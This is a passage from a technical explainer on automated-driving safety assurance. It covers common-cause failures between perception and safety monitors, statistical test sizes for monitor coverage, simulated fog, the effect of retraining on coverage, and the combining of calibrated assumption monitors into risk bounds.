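A team could apply the guidewords once to perception and once to the domain check, then look for causes that appear in both tables. Under "Late," perception might detect a stopped car late because of low contrast or an overloaded processor. The domain check might raise its alarm late because it averages over several seconds or runs on the same overloaded processor. The overload would appear in both tables, which makes it a candidate common cause.

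A search for common causes can show that the components share something, but not how often it makes both fail. It also finds only the causes the team thinks of. Operating records can help with both problems. The nuclear industry collects them, for example in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Operational Experience on Common-Cause Failures due to External Environmental Factors* (2025). A similar collection for automated cars would have to include near misses as well as crashes.

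### Counting failures together

To measure how often both components fail together, a test must record both results at the same moment, along with the conditions. Suppose the highway system drives into night fog 1,000 times.

| | Alarm in time | No alarm in time |
|---|---|---|
| Perception works | 830 | 70 |
| Perception fails | 70 | 30 |

In 1,000 test cases, perception fails 100 times and the check misses 100 times. If one supplier had tested the network and another had tested the check, each would have reported a failure rate of 10%, and the carmaker might have multiplied the rates and expected 10 joint failures. There are actually 30, so the check catches 70% of perception failures instead of 90%. Nobody could calculate the number of joint failures from the two separate reports.

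The carmaker needs such a table for each condition. An alarm that comes too late for the car to stop belongs in the right-hand column, even if the check recognised the fog.

Testing for independence also requires knowing when perception failed. Developers often compare its output with a more accurate reference system, but *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues) notes that such field tests take enormous effort and that producing the reference data is slow. In fog, a reference lidar may also miss the same stopped car as the camera, and the test would then record a joint failure as a success. On a test track, engineers can avoid this by placing dummies and parked cars at surveyed positions.

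### How many failures a test needs

Suppose that, when perception fails, the check misses with probability m. If the failures in a test are independent samples, the probability of seeing no misses in n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. To support a claim that m is at most 10% with 95% confidence, developers need an n for which a check with m = 10% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29

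For a claim of at most 1%, the same calculation gives 299. If the developers decided before the test to allow one miss, the requirements rise to 46 and 473.

The test is hard to pass even for a check that meets the claim. A check with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would have only a 5% chance of catching all 299 perception failures. To have about a three in four chance of passing, its true miss rate would have to be 0.1%.

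These are numbers of perception failures. The expected number of drives into fog is much larger, given the failure rates in the earlier table.

| | Perception fails | Encounters for 29 failures | Encounters for 299 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day fog | 2% | 1,450 | 14,950 |
| Night fog | 10% | 290 | 2,990 |
| Glare | 50% | 58 | 598 |

The less often perception fails in a condition, the longer it takes to collect enough failures to measure the check's coverage there. Pooling failures across conditions would save time but weaken the claim. If only 3 of 29 pooled failures happened in glare, and the check missed none, its miss rate in glare could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

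The failures also have to be independent of one another, which 299 frames from half a minute in one fog bank are not. A standard correction divides the number of samples by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number taken from each fog bank and r is the correlation between misses in the same bank. With 30 failures from each of ten banks and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 failures count as about 19 independent ones, too few to support even the 10% claim.

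If the check missed nothing, the test can't be used to estimate r, because there are no misses to compare. A cautious assessor could then count each fog bank as one trial, in which case ten banks without a miss would support a miss rate of no more than 26%.

### Whether simulated fog can supply the failures

Simulation could produce thousands of perception failures overnight. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) accept that simulation can replace much real-world testing of software, but they consider real tests essential for perception because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to replicate.

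Simulated fog can also make the check look more reliable than it is. Many simulators add fog by reducing contrast with the factor exp(−σd). A check that estimates visibility from lost contrast uses the same formula in reverse, so it should recover the simulated visibility almost perfectly. This would show that the software calculates correctly, but not that it works when fog is patchy, headlights light it from behind the camera and drops cover the windshield. A tool that degrades each sensor's data separately, such as the fault-injection software by Possenti and colleagues, can also miss a common cause unless engineers coordinate the settings.

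Simulation is more useful for finding joint failures than for ruling them out. If perception and the domain monitor both fail in a plausible simulated scene, engineers have a specific case to reproduce on a track. A simulated miss rate of 1% is evidence about the real miss rate only to the extent that simulated failures match real ones.

Developers can test whether simulated fog produces the same joint failures as real fog. They could photograph the same scenes in clear air and in real fog, add simulated fog to the clear images, and record whether the monitor, the perception system, both or neither failed on each foggy image. If the real fog produces 30 joint failures and the simulated fog produces 5, the simulation is missing a common cause, even if it gives the right failure rate for each component.

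### What a small correlation does to a test plan

Reliability engineers have tried to include dependence in their test plans from the start. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated that a carmaker would have to drive for 19.2 million hours to be 95% sure that a sensor makes a dangerous error less than once in 10 million hours, even if the sensor made no errors during the test.

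The model allows a different error rate in each kind of weather, so the test must have the same mix of weather as the region where the car will drive. If it snows there 5% of the time, 960,000 of the test hours must be in snow. Berk and colleagues also count several errors in a row as one event, since a brief error rarely matters and consecutive errors often have the same cause.

In one analysis, three identical sensors decide by majority vote, so the system fails when at least two are wrong in the same measurement cycle. Each sensor makes one error in 10 million hours. If the errors are independent, the system fails at a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. A correlation of 0.00001 makes the failure rate roughly 7 million times higher, at about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

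Even a small correlation between sensor errors has a large effect because, when errors are rare, the correlation is approximately the probability that one sensor fails given that another has. If the sensors were independent, that probability would be about one in a trillion for a measurement cycle of 0.05 seconds. A correlation of 0.00001 raises it to about one in 100,000, which is millions of times higher.

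Redundancy can still shorten the test considerably. If the whole system is allowed to fail once in 10 million hours and the sensors are independent, 40 hours of testing can show that each sensor is reliable enough. With a correlation of 0.0001, this takes 5,900 hours. But the carmaker must also show that the correlation is that low, which Berk and colleagues expect to take more testing than showing that the sensors are reliable enough.

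To support a claim that the correlation is at most 0.0001 by counting errors, the carmaker would need about 30,000 independent sensor errors, none of which coincided with an error in another sensor. In the 5,900-hour plan, each sensor may make one error in about 3,000 hours, so three sensors would take about 30 million hours to produce that many. By this rough estimate, measuring the correlation would take at least as long as testing the whole system directly.

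A carmaker can greatly reduce the driving needed by testing in the conditions that cause the failures. In glare, where the highway system's perception fails half the time, about 600 separate encounters should yield the 299 failures needed for a 1% claim. This works only for causes the engineers have identified, which is why the design search matters. Evidence about unidentified causes still comes mainly from ordinary driving and accumulates slowly.

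### Why retraining restarts the measurement

A monitor's coverage, measured with one version of a driving network, may not apply to the next. The difficulty-function model predicts this, and Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli observed it in a driving simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). They trained a neural network to drive a car through a city and saved five versions at different stages of training. A separate safety monitor was meant to brake if the car was about to hit something. It used software without machine learning and a lidar, which the driving network did not use.

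Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which differed in route and traffic. The researchers let the network drive alone until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each recorded trip with the monitor's braking switched on for the last two seconds before the crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so an alarm that came too late did not count. The table below compares the second and fifth versions in normal traffic, with figures per 1,000 km calculated from the researchers' results.

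| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the monitor | 500 | 290 |
| Crashes that the monitor prevents | 380 | 165 |
| Crashes that remain | 120 | 125 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% |

Further training made the network much safer on its own, but the car with the monitor became slightly less safe. Crashes that the monitor could prevent fell by more than half, while those it could not prevent rose slightly. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version of the network had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it.

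An engineer who measured coverage with the second version and assumed that it still applied to the fifth would have predicted 107 crashes per 1,000 km for the fifth, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual figure was 174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The monitor's coverage fell even though it had a separate sensor, because the remaining crashes were harder for it to catch. This can happen without fog or a dirty lens affecting both components. Similarly, a carmaker might train its perception system on thousands of foggy images, which would remove the failures that the domain check catches best and leave mostly failures in glare.

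Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even the best version crashed far more often than any real car could be allowed to, and the simulation did not let the monitor's false alarms cause crashes. The car was also still safer with the fifth version than with the first, which had 228 crashes per 1,000 km in normal traffic with the monitor on. But the study rules out a safety argument that simply assumes constant coverage. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the network and monitor together every time the network changes.

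Collecting perception failures can require more driving as perception improves. If retraining halves the failure rate in night fog from 10% to 5%, collecting 299 failures takes about 5,980 encounters instead of 2,990. Developers can save some driving by storing the original sensor data and running the retrained network on it. According to Hoss and colleagues, an industry white paper recommends this, provided that developers validate the replay system and keep the test recordings separate from those used in development.

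Developers can also use replay for a more targeted comparison of the old and retrained networks. If the check is unchanged and does not read the network's outputs or internal signals, retraining can add joint failures only in scenes where the new network fails and the old one succeeded. Developers can search the recordings for these scenes and see whether the check raised an alarm in each. Finding no new joint failures is reassuring only for the kinds of scenes in the recordings.

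### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A safety proof may depend on more than visibility. It might also assume that the brakes respond as the model predicts and that the car started from a safe distance. The framework that Ruchkin and colleagues propose for monitoring such assumptions has three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula for which of them must hold.
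2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate it on recorded data. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, the assumption holds 80% of the time when the monitor's output is 80%.
3. Combine the outputs into one confidence, using a composition function suited to the formula.

The study tested five composition functions for combining the monitors' confidences. The product multiplies the confidences, and the weighted average gives more weight to monitors whose outputs vary less. The power product raises each confidence to the power of the number of monitors before multiplying, which makes the result more cautious. With two monitors that each give 90%, these three functions produce 81%, 90% and 66%. The other two, logistic regression and a sequential Bayesian estimate, learn from data in which all the monitors ran at the same time.

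In one case study, a simulated car with a weak engine had to climb a hill within a time limit. In the other, a simulated underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, although one of its fins sometimes got stuck. The table shows how well each function predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that a safe moment receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Overconfidence is the most that the stated confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safety, in percentage points.

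| | Ranking score, car | Ranking score, underwater | Overconfidence, car | Overconfidence, underwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 78% | 82% | 18 | 18 |
| Weighted average | 74% | 81% | 47 | 42 |
| Power product | 78% | 82% | 18 | None |
| Logistic regression | 76% | 83% | None | 14 |
| Sequential Bayes | 76% | 92% | 57 | 22 |

Combining the monitors improved on the best single monitor, which scored 70% for the car and 80% for the underwater vehicle. Data on how the monitors behave together also helped in some respects, but the Bayesian estimate was badly overconfident for the car. The weighted average is risky because a high confidence in one assumption can offset a low confidence in another, even when the proof requires both to hold.

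Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error from combining confidences by product or weighted average, but only if the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence. They consider this condition approximately true in their case studies, and conservative unless the same cause can violate more than one assumption. Neither case study included a camera or weather.

Shared causes are most dangerous where a safety argument relies on redundancy. Suppose each of two assumptions holds with a probability of 90%. If the proof needs only one of them, such as at least one working sensor out of two, assuming independence gives a 99% probability that the guarantee holds. If the two always fail together, the true figure is 90%, so the guarantee is ten times more likely to be lost than calculated. If the proof instead needs both, assuming independence is too cautious, because it gives 81%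 when the true figure is still 90%.

Shared causes can also make the monitors' confidence too high. Suppose two monitors use the driving camera, and each reports 95% confidence that its assumption holds. If each assumption does hold in 95% of the moments when its monitor reports that figure, both monitors are calibrated at that output. But if all the violations happen in glare, 95% may be far too high whenever the sun is low. Calibrating the monitors separately for each condition would reveal this, but it requires the same kind of data as measuring coverage by condition.

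### What a conditional proof can support

Whenever the car becomes unsafe, the proof's assumption either holds or fails. If it fails, the check either raises an alarm or stays silent. These cases give an upper limit on the total risk:

P(unsafe) ≤ P(unsafe and assumption holds)
+ P(assumption fails and check silent)
+ P(assumption fails, alarm raised, fallback unsafe)

The fallback is whatever follows the alarm, such as the driver taking over or the car stopping by itself. The formula gives a limit instead of an exact value because the second term counts every silent failure as unsafe, although the car will often avoid harm by chance.

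For the highway system, suppose the assumption is that perception's error stays within the tolerance in its contract. The proof then covers only the first term, which would be zero if the model of the car were perfect. Common causes increase the second term, the probability that perception and the check fail together.

The next table gives percentages of driving time, assuming that perception fails only outside the ODD, where the car spends 1% of its time, and that the fallback is unsafe after 1% of alarms. It also includes an allowance of 0.001% for errors in the model.

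| | First term | Second term | Third term | Limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A, wrongly assuming independence | 0.001% | 0.0088% | 0.0008% | 0.011% |
| Check A, with its actual joint failures | 0.001% | 0.0331% | 0.0006% | 0.035% |
| Check C | 0.001% | 0.0024% | 0.0009% | 0.004% |

With check A, the second term makes up 95% of the limit. A more precise proof would hardly change the total, but assuming independence would understate it by a factor of more than three.

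Testing can reduce the second term only by showing what the check does when perception fails. Perception fails for 0.092% of driving time in this example, so the second term could be that high without evidence of how often both fail together. If the check caught all 29 independent perception failures in a test, drawn from the same mix of conditions as on the road, this upper limit would fall to 0.0092% with 95% confidence. With 299 failures, it would fall to 0.00092%.

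The choice of assumption affects which term the risk falls under. If the proof assumed only that visibility was above 150 m, perception failures at 160 m would move to the first term, and a harmless miss at 140 m would count in the second. The total would still be a valid bound, but a carmaker that tested the check only against the visibility limit would have no evidence about the failures at 160 m.

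Fog can also raise the third term if the fallback relies on the driving camera to find the shoulder. If the fallback is unsafe after 20% of alarms instead of 1%, the third term with check C rises to 0.018%, more than seven times the second. A fallback that works without the camera, such as slowing down in the current lane under radar control, would then help more than a better check.
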